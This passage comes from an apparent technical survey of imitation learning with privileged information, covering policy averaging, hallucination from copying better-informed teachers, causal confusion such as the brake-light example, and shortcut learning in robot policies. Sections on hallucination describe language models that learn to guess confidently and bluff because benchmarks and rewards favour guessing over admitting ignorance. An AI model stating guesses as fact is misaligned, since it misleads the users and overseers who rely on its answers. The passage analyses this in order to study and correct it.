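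Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on four artificial problems with 50 features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples. They set both λ and T to 1 and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average accuracy of the teacher, a student trained on x and y alone, and a distilled student.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Ordinary student | Distilled student | Can one compute x* from x? |
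|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96% | 88% | 95% | Yes |
| Features without the noise that the student sees | 90% | 68% | 70% | No |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% | Yes |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% | No |

Distillation nearly closed the gap in two of the problems and made no significant difference in the others. Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain that where the teacher saw clean features, the noise was independent of everything the teacher was given, so the teacher could not help the student remove it. The noise was also as large as the signal, so even a student with unlimited examples could be right only 75% of the time.

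For the problem in which the relevant features varied, the paper points out that the correct rule is not linear in x, while the student was a linear classifier. A more basic obstacle is that the three relevant features were chosen at random for each example and nothing in x showed which three they were, so a more flexible student could not have identified them either.

The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, fits all four results. In the two successes, the student's input contained what the teacher used, and the student only needed help finding it among 50 features. In the two failures, the student's input lacked what the teacher used.

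Even when the teacher helped, it only let the student learn from fewer examples what more data would have taught it anyway. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) reran the noisy-label problem with more data. The ordinary student's accuracy rose from 87% with 200 examples to 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. The distilled student had 95% throughout, so the teacher saved it about 1,800 examples.

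Some reported gains were not due to privileged information. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also distilled a teacher that saw full-size images of handwritten digits into a student that saw reduced ones, and found a significant improvement with 300 or 500 examples. Provodin and colleagues found that the improvement disappeared when they trained all the models for longer. They also tested a different method, which trains part of a network with access to x*, and got the same benefit after replacing x* with zeros.

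They then tried both methods on four real datasets and found no benefit on any of them. One task was to predict whether an online shopper would buy something, with the shopper's later clicks as privileged information. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the teacher scored 73.2, an ordinary student 63.1 and a distilled student 62.9. Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence that the paradigm works in realistic settings. That may be too strong, since three of the datasets had between about 90,000 and 900,000 examples, and in theory the benefit is largest when data are scarce. But the clicks, like the complications during surgery, had not yet happened when the student had to predict.

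### From labels to actions

These methods are now mostly of historical interest, but language-model research in 2026 still uses their vocabulary. In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an instance of learning using privileged information, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) takes its definition of the term from Vapnik and Vashist. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that serve customers and plan trips.

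However, the theory is harder to apply to actions than the vocabulary is. A biopsy has the same correct label whether or not anyone has read the report, so the teacher and the student have the same target. The student's task is well defined even when it lacks something important, as in the surgery example. If 30% of patients with the same records develop complications, the best prediction from those records is 30%. A student trained without privileged information will also learn to predict 30% given enough data, so privileged information can only help it learn this sooner.

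With actions, the right choice can depend on the hidden context. Penaloza and colleagues use, as one kind of privileged information, a record of the steps another model took to complete the same task, such as looking up a customer by name. A teacher with this record could look up the right customer immediately, but a student without it should first ask for the customer's name. As with checking for the parcel, more examples of the teacher's behaviour would not teach the student to ask. An average of the teacher's actions would also be less useful than an average of labels, because a 30% chance of complications is a good prediction but going to the left shelf 30% of the time is a poor way to find a parcel.

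## What a student learns when the deciding information is missing

Weihs and colleagues proved that when a teacher's choices depend on something the student cannot see, the behavioural cloning student with the lowest loss averages the teacher's probabilities for each action over every hidden context that fits what the student has observed. A small extension of their short proof gives the part of the loss that no student can remove.

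### The best possible copy

Fix the student's history, h, and let P(c | h) be how often the hidden context is c in training data with that history. Write teacher(a | h, c) for the teacher's probability of taking action a. The student's average cross-entropy loss is

−Σ P(c | h) × teacher(a | h, c) × log student(a | h)

summed over all contexts and actions. The last factor does not contain c, so we can multiply the first two and add them up over contexts before doing anything else. This gives the average teacher:

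mean(a | h) = Σ P(c | h) × teacher(a | h, c)

The loss is now the cross-entropy between this average and the student, which we can split in two:

loss = entropy of the mean + KL(mean ‖ student)

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain a distribution is. Only the KL divergence depends on the student, and it is zero only when the student matches the mean. The proof assumes that the student is flexible enough to match it.

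Hossain and colleagues prove the same result for language models that learn from a copy of themselves with a worked solution in view. Here h is the problem and everything written so far, a is the next token, and c is the solution. Their loss is the forward KL divergence from the teacher, which leaves out the teacher's own randomness. The smallest value it can reach is

entropy of the mean − average entropy of the teacher

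This is the conditional mutual information between the action and the hidden context, or how much learning c would reduce uncertainty about the teacher's next action. It is zero only if the teacher would act the same way whatever c was. If c determines which of three doors the teacher opens, and each door is equally likely, it is log 3, or about 1.10 nats.

More data would help the student estimate the mean, and a larger network could match it more closely, but both reduce only the KL divergence between the mean and the student. The mutual information does not depend on the student's policy, so reducing it requires changing what the student observes or how the teacher acts. In the parcel example, where the teacher always went to the correct shelf, the mutual information is the 0.33 loss that the clone could not get below.

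A larger student can still help when it could work out the hidden context itself. Hossain and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem determines its solution, so a capable enough student might not need to be shown it. Seeing the solution raised their small model's rate of recovery from failed attempts by 40 percentage points, but raised that of a model with 4 billion parameters by only 17, from 50% to 67%. Greater skill would not help a student work out which of three identical doors hides a prize.

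### Poisoned doors

The average of several good policies can be a very bad policy. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent chooses one of four doors. Opening the first door earns 1 point, but it has a combination lock. The code is the same in every game, but nobody tells the agent what it is, and a wrong code earns 0. The other three doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each game, earns 2 points, and opening either of the others loses 2 points.

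The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and always opens it. The student sees three identical doors, so its best copy of the teacher opens each of them a third of the time. Its average score is

(2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −2/3

An agent that doesn't know where the prize is should learn the code and open the first door every time, which earns an average reward of 1. The teacher never does this, so a student that imitates it doesn't either, and scores worse on average than it would by deliberately entering the wrong code.

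Reinforcement learning after cloning may not fix this. The student would then get low scores for choosing bad doors, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the student sometimes tries, and the clone has learned to give the locked door a probability close to zero. If it does try the locked door and enters a wrong code, it gets 0, which is better than its usual score. It may therefore come to prefer that door, but it still has to find the code.

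In the experiments, the code had ten symbols with three options each, giving 59,049 possible codes. Training lasted 300,000 steps, enough to try about 27,000 codes if the agent did nothing else. Cloning scored about −0.6, and DAgger, which has the teacher label the situations the student reaches, did no better. The best combination of imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored −0.17, worse than reinforcement learning alone, which scored 0. The researchers' own method, described in a later section, scored 1.

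### The lighthouse corridor

In the other example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and a coin toss decides which end has the goal. Suppose each end is 20 steps away and the student can see only one step ahead. A teacher that knows where the goal is takes 20 steps. A sensible student would walk towards either end until it could see whether the goal was there, and turn back if it wasn't. This takes 39 steps on average.

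Now suppose the teacher labels every possible history of the student's movements, equally often for each position of the goal. Until the student has seen an end of the corridor, half of the labels are "left" and half are "right". The copy therefore tosses a coin at every step. A random walk takes an average of 19² = 361 steps to get 19 steps from the middle, where the student can finally see an end, and it then needs another 20 on average to reach the goal. The total is 381 steps, nearly ten times as many as the sensible student takes. (If the training data contained only the teacher's own trips, a step to the right would itself reveal that the goal was on the right. That causes a different problem, which a later section covers.)

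Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version in which they varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Cloned students were nearly optimal when both could see equally far, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. The largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst students. In this task, reinforcement learning after cloning did recover much of the lost performance, because a student that wanders at random eventually reaches the goal and gets a reward, whereas a student that opens random doors almost never enters the right code.

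### Acts that an informed teacher never shows

An average of policies gives an action zero probability if every policy in it does. This is why the clone in the parcel example never checked, and why a clone won't ask or hedge if its teacher never did. The teacher's goal would often require these actions of someone who knew less. Cloning therefore systematically leaves out part of what the goal implies, because the teacher knew enough not to need them.

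Weihs and colleagues isolate this problem in a task where the student has to cross a maze and stepping into lava ends the episode. The maze is dark until the student uses a switch, after which the lights stay on. The teacher has a complete map and takes the shortest path, lit or dark, so it never uses the switch. Its labels are correct at every step, but a student in the dark cannot tell which label belongs to which place.

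Cloned students scored 0 out of a possible 1 in the dark maze. They scored 0.88 in a larger maze that was lit from the start, so they could learn to follow the teacher when they could see. Reinforcement learning also scored 0 in the dark maze, both alone and after cloning, so the switch was hard to discover even without a teacher. But a demonstration is supposed to spare the student that discovery. Anyone who wanted to cross the maze and knew what the switch did would have used it immediately, and a teacher with the same goal but no map could have shown the student how to use it.

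### People as teachers

People who write examples for a language model usually know things that the model does not. Researchers have argued since at least 2021 that this can teach a model to make things up.

Suppose a company trains a model on chats in which its staff helped customers while looking at their accounts. A customer asks about a refund, and an employee replies, "We sent it on Tuesday, so you should have it by Friday." The training data includes the chat but not the account. At best, the model can predict each weekday as often as staff named it in similar chats. When it answers a new customer, it picks a day at random in those proportions, then continues as an employee would after naming that day.

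Sampling from an average over hidden facts gives the same results as guessing the facts and then acting as if they were known. The model's reply will be as confident as that of the employee, who had seen the account, so neither the customer nor the company could tell from it that the model was guessing. The training data probably include some chats in which an employee asked the customer a question. The model will learn to ask about as often as the staff did, although it has less information and should ask more often.

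The reverse problem arises when the model knows more than the person. If someone looks up the boiling point of every chemical they write about, a model that already knows the boiling points will learn to look them up too. It may also ignore relevant things it knows, because the person's answers did not depend on them. This wastes time and could lead testers to underestimate the model, but it is usually less dangerous than confident guessing. A model could have both problems in different subjects.

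This problem can arise even when teacher and student have the same facts. Suppose a person who is good at mental arithmetic has a calculator that costs a little to use, and so rarely uses it. A model that imitates this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely. A more capable model would have less of a problem here, because the answer follows from what it has already seen.

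Cloning rewards accurate probabilities, which is compatible with this argument because a model can have accurate probabilities and still write sentences that express no doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reproduces measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. When it gave an answer a probability of 70%, the answer was correct about 70% of the time. Similarly, the refund model might give Tuesday a probability of 20% and be right in 20% of the chats where it writes "Tuesday". Its probabilities would be well calibrated, but the customer would see only the sentence, which expresses no doubt.

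Some distillation methods can distort the probabilities as well. Ye and colleagues' context distillation, for example, uses the reverse KL divergence, for which the best student is a geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose "yes" is correct 90% of the time, and a teacher with access to the correct answer always gives that answer a probability of 99%. The teacher's average probability for "yes" is about 89%, but the best student gives it about 97.5%.

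*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that reverse-KL distillation from a better-informed teacher produces students that express extreme confidence. It also proves that if the extra information makes the teacher more accurate, the teacher's success rate is too high a confidence target for a student that lacks that information. For example, a teacher that is right 80% of the time when it sees the solution might teach a student to report 80% confidence in answers that are right only 40% of the time.

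### Training on facts the model does not know

If the argument about people is right, fine-tuning a model on correct answers it could not have known should teach it to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) test this most directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. They predicted that on unfamiliar questions the fine-tuned model would fall back on a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that best fits all the unfamiliar training examples together. For supervised training, this is policy averaging, with the missing fact as the hidden context.

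In one experiment, a model was trained on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions on new questions approached an even spread as the questions became less familiar. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were instead half B and half C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar new questions moved towards that split, but it still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

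They also tried three sets of labels for trivia questions:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said that instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels spread over questions at random, it said it about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

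The last result matters because ordinary human text already contains many admissions of ignorance. People write them when they don't know something themselves, but copying them helps the student only if they occur where the student doesn't know either. Whoever writes the labels therefore has to know what the student knows.

People often cite *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) for the same argument, but its experiment measured something different. The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions such as where a place is located. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts with ten different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on test questions fell roughly in proportion to how many unknown facts it learned. If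 training stopped early, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them.

The model also became less accurate on facts it had known well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before was 96% with early stopping and 56% after it had learned the whole training set. A habit of guessing when it lacks the answer would not by itself explain this, since the model knew these answers before the training.

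*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible causes: training teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge, new facts use up the model's limited capacity, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. The researchers taught small models invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", but all were equally unknown to the models.

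With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented names resembled real ones, but by no more than 4 points when they were random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, partly random names had effects in between. A general habit of guessing or a shortage of capacity should have caused similar damage with either kind of name, so Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a consistent finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers from those facts become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that has learned that Bergadena is in Greece may then place Milan there too.

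This is good evidence that Gekhman and colleagues' result was mostly not due to cloned guessing. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that cloned guessing happens, because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. The argument about better-informed people concerns questions the model never knew the answer to. Kang and colleagues tested those, and they would not predict much change on familiar questions anyway. So fine-tuning on unknown facts probably causes two separate problems, with the model forgetting some facts it knew and also guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

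### Training and scoring that reward guesses

Kalai and colleagues offer a rival explanation of why models make things up, without mentioning what the people being imitated know. One part covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the other covers what happens afterwards.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that a well-calibrated model will make errors after pretraining even if every statement in its training text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular birthday cannot work it out. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many do not appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model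 of the text.

This part of Kalai and colleagues' account is closer to policy averaging than it first seems. The writer of an obituary knew the person's date of birth. A model without that information can best predict the text by spreading its probability over the possible dates, but when it generates a date, it states it as plainly as the obituary did. Kalai and colleagues mainly explain how many facts a model will lack, while the argument about informed teachers mainly explains why the model still writes as if it had them.

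The other part of their account is more clearly a rival explanation. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. They argue that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for such tests. On this view, even perfect demonstrations of honesty would not be enough if later training and selection favoured models that bluff.

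Kang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right, because demonstrations can create a habit of guessing and later rewards can preserve or remove it. Their supervised models learned to guess from correct answers alone, with no score that favoured guessing. They also trained models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored 0, they increasingly abstained. Both behaviours fit the scoring, since a random guess among four options averages −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

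The causes can also act in sequence when the teacher is itself a model. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that student models answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, the students had become overconfident, which the paper attributes to teachers that had learned overconfidence from their own rewards. Such a teacher need not have more information than the student, and may only have learned to sound sure, which the student then copies.

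Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each test how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is 90%, a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would earn 0. Answering would then raise the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%. This would remove the incentive to bluff, and nobody would need to determine in advance which questions the model can answer.

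"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that its theory leaves out hidden context, such as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. The best response there may be to ask which kind the user means. Scoring that gives credit only for correct answers, and treats a clarifying question the same as "I don't know", would still not encourage asking. A person who already knew what the user meant would also have had no reason to demonstrate asking.

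## How students come to rely on the wrong cues

A student that averages over hidden facts at least makes the best use of what it can see. A student can do worse if it sees the reason for the teacher's action but relies on something else that usually accompanies that reason. Researchers call this causal confusion, or causal misidentification.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

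Suppose a drive lasts 100 time steps, and a pedestrian is in the road for 20 consecutive steps in the middle. The teacher brakes for exactly those 20 steps, and the light at each step shows whether the teacher was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches the teacher on 98 steps. It is wrong only on the first step of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first step after braking ends, when the light is still on. It would also score 98% on new recordings of the same teacher. But a car that follows this rule would never brake, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes.

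De Haan and colleagues explain this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The previous situation and the previous action affect everything the student sees now. Some of what it sees, such as the pedestrian, affects what the teacher does next. They call the features that don't, such as the light, nuisance variables. The light still predicts the teacher's braking, because a pedestrian caused it to come on a moment ago and is probably still there.

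The light predicts braking in any recording of the teacher, including recordings kept back for testing. It stops being a reliable cue when the student drives, because the student's own actions then control the light. In do-notation, P(brake | light on) is high, but P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, because switching the light on by hand would not make the teacher brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a student that matches the teacher under every such intervention must have the correct causal graph.

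### Lower loss and worse performance

To test for causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues let students see the teacher's previous action. They used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a steep hill, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action appeared as an extra number in the observation in MountainCar and Hopper, and as a symbol on the screen in the Atari games. Control students had the same networks and demonstrations, but saw random noise instead of the extra number, or a screen without the symbol.

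All the students reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. The control students' rewards approached the teacher's as the number of demonstrations grew. Students that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they had a lower held-out loss than the control students but scored worse. A developer who chose between the two by held-out loss, the usual method, would have picked the worse player.

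De Haan and colleagues also cite results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained students to drive on the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some students received the car's recent path as an additional input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
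| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly the student predicts the teacher. Students given history predicted the teacher better but drove much worse. Ordinary overfitting would not explain this, because it would also have raised the held-out perplexity. The table does not show which feature the students relied on, so the result is a symptom of causal confusion rather than a direct observation of it.

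Driving researchers call a related symptom the inertia problem. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) describes cars trained by imitation that stop, for example at a traffic light, and then often stay stopped. In recordings of a good driver, a car that is stationary now is usually stationary a moment later, so a student that learns to keep doing the same thing predicts the driver's actions accurately but drives poorly.

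### When the true cause is hidden

In the brake-light example, the student could see the pedestrian. Now suppose the pedestrian is behind a van, where only a teacher with a map can see them, and the student has only the current picture. The light was off for 80 steps of the drive, and the teacher braked on one of them. It was on for 20 steps, and the teacher braked on 19. If nothing else in the picture indicates that the pedestrian is there, the student with the lowest loss brakes with probability 1/80 when the light is off and 19/20 when it is on.

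If it samples from these probabilities, it will brake about a fifth of the time, in stretches that average 20 steps, just as the teacher did. But the stretches will have nothing to do with pedestrians. This student has not picked the wrong feature. The light is a proxy for the hidden pedestrian, and it is the best predictor the student has. (A later section covers students that go on to treat their own actions as evidence about what is hidden.)

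People often describe both failures as causal confusion. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) separate them and restrict their method to nuisance variables that the student can see. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) note that work on causal confusion implicitly assumes that nothing relevant is hidden. The two failures need different remedies. Covering the light helps a student that can see the pedestrian, because it then has to use the pedestrian to predict the teacher's actions. If the pedestrian is hidden, a student with the light covered brakes with probability 1/5 at every step, which is no safer.

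Noise that neither the teacher nor the student sees is another source of misleading correlations, which Shao and colleagues illustrate with airline pricing. Airline staff set prices using knowledge of seasons and events that the records leave out. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know about when they set their margins, then change the final price. A student that clones the recorded prices will copy the effects of these costs as if they were part of the staff's policy. Shao and colleagues correct for this by using only older history to separate policy from noise, assuming that noise from long enough ago is unrelated to noise now.

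Hidden causes also make it harder to tell whether a student is ignoring visible ones. Take the parcel example, in which a lamp points to the correct shelf 90% of the time, and suppose the student can see the parcel itself on half of its trips. A good student goes to the parcel when it is visible and follows the lamp otherwise. A confused student always follows the lamp. They would perform as follows:

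| | Lamp correct 90% of the time | Lamp random |
|---|---|---|
| Good student, all trips | 95% | 75% |
| Confused student, all trips | 90% | 50% |
| Good student, parcel visible | 100% | 100% |
| Confused student, parcel visible | 90% | 50% |

When the lamp works, the two students' scores differ by only five percentage points, and a tester who does not know how often the parcel is visible cannot tell whether 90% is the best possible score. Breaking the lamp makes both students worse, so a drop in performance does not show that a student is confused. To find out, the tester has to break the lamp and look only at trips where the parcel was visible. This requires knowing the teacher's reason and whether the student could see it, and recordings of a better-informed teacher usually contain neither.

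### Searching for the true causes

Analysing the recordings can fail to reveal the true causes of the teacher's actions, even when those causes are visible. De Haan and colleagues show this in MountainCar by measuring the mutual information between each feature and the teacher's action. The two real causes had 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action had 0.654, so the strength of the correlation does not identify the real causes. A standard method is to test whether a feature still gives information about the action once the previous state and action are known. But the car's motion follows from its previous state and action, so the features add nothing new. All three fell below 0.03 bits, and anyone relying on the test would have concluded that none of them mattered.

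Their remedy is to try out different hypotheses about the causes. With n features, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs, and 30 features already give more than a billion. Instead of training a policy for each, they train a single network that covers all of them:

1. For each training example, choose a random subset of the features.
2. Set the other features to zero, and tell the network which ones it has.
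3. Train it to predict the teacher's action from what remains.

The result is a graph-parameterised policy, which can act on any subset of the features. De Haan and colleagues search for the right subset in two ways. One is policy execution, in which the student repeatedly picks a subset, acts on it for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the reward, and the student increasingly picks subsets with high predicted reward. The regression has only one weight per feature, so the student doesn't have to try every subset.

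The student can instead collect situations by acting, then ask the teacher what to do in those where relying on different subsets of the cues leads to the most different actions. One example is a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. Such moments made up 1% of the recorded drive above, but asking the teacher about one of them is enough to tell the two rules apart.

With policy execution, students in MountainCar and Hopper came close to the control students after tens of episodes, and the search found the correct causes. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first used another network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 features. In Pong and UpNDown, the students then matched control students given the same compressed pictures, and in Enduro they improved. Expert queries also found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which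 took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the teacher more often does not always mean scoring more points.

The method works best if each feature represents one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of MountainCar together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. With policy execution, the student also learns which features matter from its reward in the task, which behavioural cloning does not have because the demonstrations do not include it.

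Samsami and colleagues chose features from recordings alone. Their program kept a feature only if its past values helped to predict the car's future speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. Only 2 of 128 features met it, and in a driving simulator the method cut inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. However, the criterion identifies true causes only if the program observes everything that might affect the speed, which it doesn't when the teacher brakes for a pedestrian the program can't see.

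### Randomised starts and human markers

Pfrommer and colleagues need neither rewards nor a teacher that answers questions. Their method uses the start of an episode, when there is no previous action for a brake light to record. They start each demonstration from a random state, then apply a statistical test to each feature of the first picture. The student keeps a feature only if it is related to a part of the true state that is also related to the teacher's actions over the next few steps. It therefore keeps a pedestrian's position in the picture but drops the brake light, which at that moment is unrelated to where anyone is.

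They prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, this procedure almost surely never discards a feature the teacher uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the teacher reacts only to features that come from the underlying state. The procedure may keep features it should discard, such as a pedestrian's shadow, which would pass the test because it depends on where the pedestrian is.

The researchers tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on moving a two-jointed arm to a target. In both tasks, a coloured mark in the corner of the picture showed the previous action. Students using the method did much better than plain clones and came close to matching students whose view of the corner had been covered by hand. They still fell short on the arm task, probably because the features were not cleanly separated. These were small demonstrations with an easily isolated cue, and the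 method needs the simulator's true state during training.

The robot that learns to reach beside the bowl instead of for the cup is harder to correct than the driver with the brake light. If the bowl is always 30 cm to the left of the cup, then "go to the cup" and "go 30 cm to the right of the bowl" give the same action in every recording, and so does any weighted average of the two. Dai and colleagues, who describe this robot, make the argument for linear policies, where a perfect correlation leaves infinitely many solutions that fit the data equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Another solution is to ask the teacher which features matter.

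The CIVIL method uses the person's markers and words in two stages. The first blanks out everything in the picture except the objects the person marked or named, and trains the robot to extract the markers' positions and predict the person's actions. The second trains another network to produce the same features from the full picture, so the robot can work without markers or instructions. In a later user study, attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds.

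In simulation, the robot learned to pick up a red block from demonstrations with the block on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. On the sides, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. The comparison favours CIVIL somewhat, because it trained on extra pictures of randomly arranged tables, labelled with the block's position, and most of the other methods had no such labels. The test also measures whether a robot can extend what it learned to new positions, a different problem from relying on the wrong object.

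All of these methods choose among features that the student can see. A marker on a parcel would show the student that the parcel matters, but if the parcel is outside the camera's view, the student will still have to follow the lamp.

### The covariate-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the brake light problem is caused by covariate shift, not by a confusion about causation. Covariate shift, which DAgger corrects, is the mismatch between the situations a student trained on and those its own actions lead it into. A student that brakes by mistake will see evidence of recent braking, brake again, and move further from anything the teacher did. On their account, the previous action is a bad feature because it predicts well and also feeds the student's mistakes back to it.

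Spencer and colleagues mainly argue that confounding requires a hidden variable, and that de Haan and colleagues' experiments have none. If the student sees everything the teacher uses, and the recordings contain every combination of features, then a flexible enough student with enough data will learn the teacher's policy. In the invented drive, the light predicts the teacher's action on 98% of steps, but the pedestrian predicts it on 100%, so a student with enough examples of the other 2% will learn to use the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame limited data, or a model that cannot represent the teacher's policy.

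They suggest a different remedy for each of three cases. If the student can represent the teacher's policy, collecting more data is enough. If it can't, but the teacher occasionally visits every situation the student will reach, a simulator can show which situations the student reaches, and training can give more weight to recorded examples that resemble them. In the invented drive, a pedestrian in the road with the light off accounts for 1% of the teacher's steps but 20% of the steps of a student that never brakes, so those examples would count 20 times as much. If the teacher never visits some of these situations, the student needs a teacher it can query, as in DAgger.

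Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning came close to the teacher on most standard benchmarks. In Hopper, for example, the clone scored 3,258 and the teacher 3,554. Other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak in some experiments. Spencer and colleagues report that it did reasonably well when they repeated those experiments with better optimisation and different models. But they do not say that their published scores come from students that saw the previous action, so these scores are not a direct test of the brake-light problem.

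The two accounts agree on a lot. Both predict that the student will rely on the previous action, that held-out loss will not reveal this, and that hiding the previous action will help. They differ more clearly on two other predictions:

- **More data.** If Spencer and colleagues are right, the harm from a visible cue should disappear as demonstrations accumulate, provided they include cases where the cue and the true cause come apart. De Haan and colleagues' results are mixed, since some students caught up with more demonstrations and others had not done so with the largest set.
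- **Cues that the student cannot affect.** If feedback is the problem, a cue such as the colour of the table should do little harm, because no action of the student's changes it. If the student has misidentified the cause, it should go wrong as soon as someone changes the table, even on its first action.

Spencer and colleagues concede that even infinite data would not solve the problem if the cause were really hidden. Their objection therefore applies to the brake light but not to the pedestrian behind the van, which is the kind of case privileged information typically creates.

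### Shortcuts in large robot policies

Recent work on robots tests the prediction about cues the student cannot affect. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It usually starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text and images, which might be expected to help it follow instructions. Researchers in this area usually call reliance on an irrelevant cue "shortcut learning".

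In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such models to put a spoon on a towel, a task in their training data. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead. The training data combined many separately collected datasets, each with its own setting, and only one included the Coke task. The models had apparently learned to infer the task from how the scene looked.

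The same shortcut appeared in an experiment with a real robot arm and π0, a large robot policy. π0 was trained on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of another instruction filmed from a different position. When the camera positions were swapped, π0 often did the task that went with the camera position instead of the one it was given, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated the shortcut. These demonstrations were unrelated to the original tasks, except that they showed that the camera position does not determine what to do.

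Adding more camera positions does not by itself stop a student from relying on the wrong cues. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. A smaller model's success on new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero, because the position now identified the task exactly.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the simulated version with more models. When camera and instruction conflicted, π0 followed the camera in 99% of trials and the instruction in none. The robot cannot move this camera, so feedback does not explain the result. The model's internal state in the first frame, before the robot had moved, was also a good predictor of how often it would take the shortcut. The failure is still covariate shift in the broad sense, since the training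 data never contained these combinations of camera and instruction. But it does not depend on accumulated mistakes, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct it.

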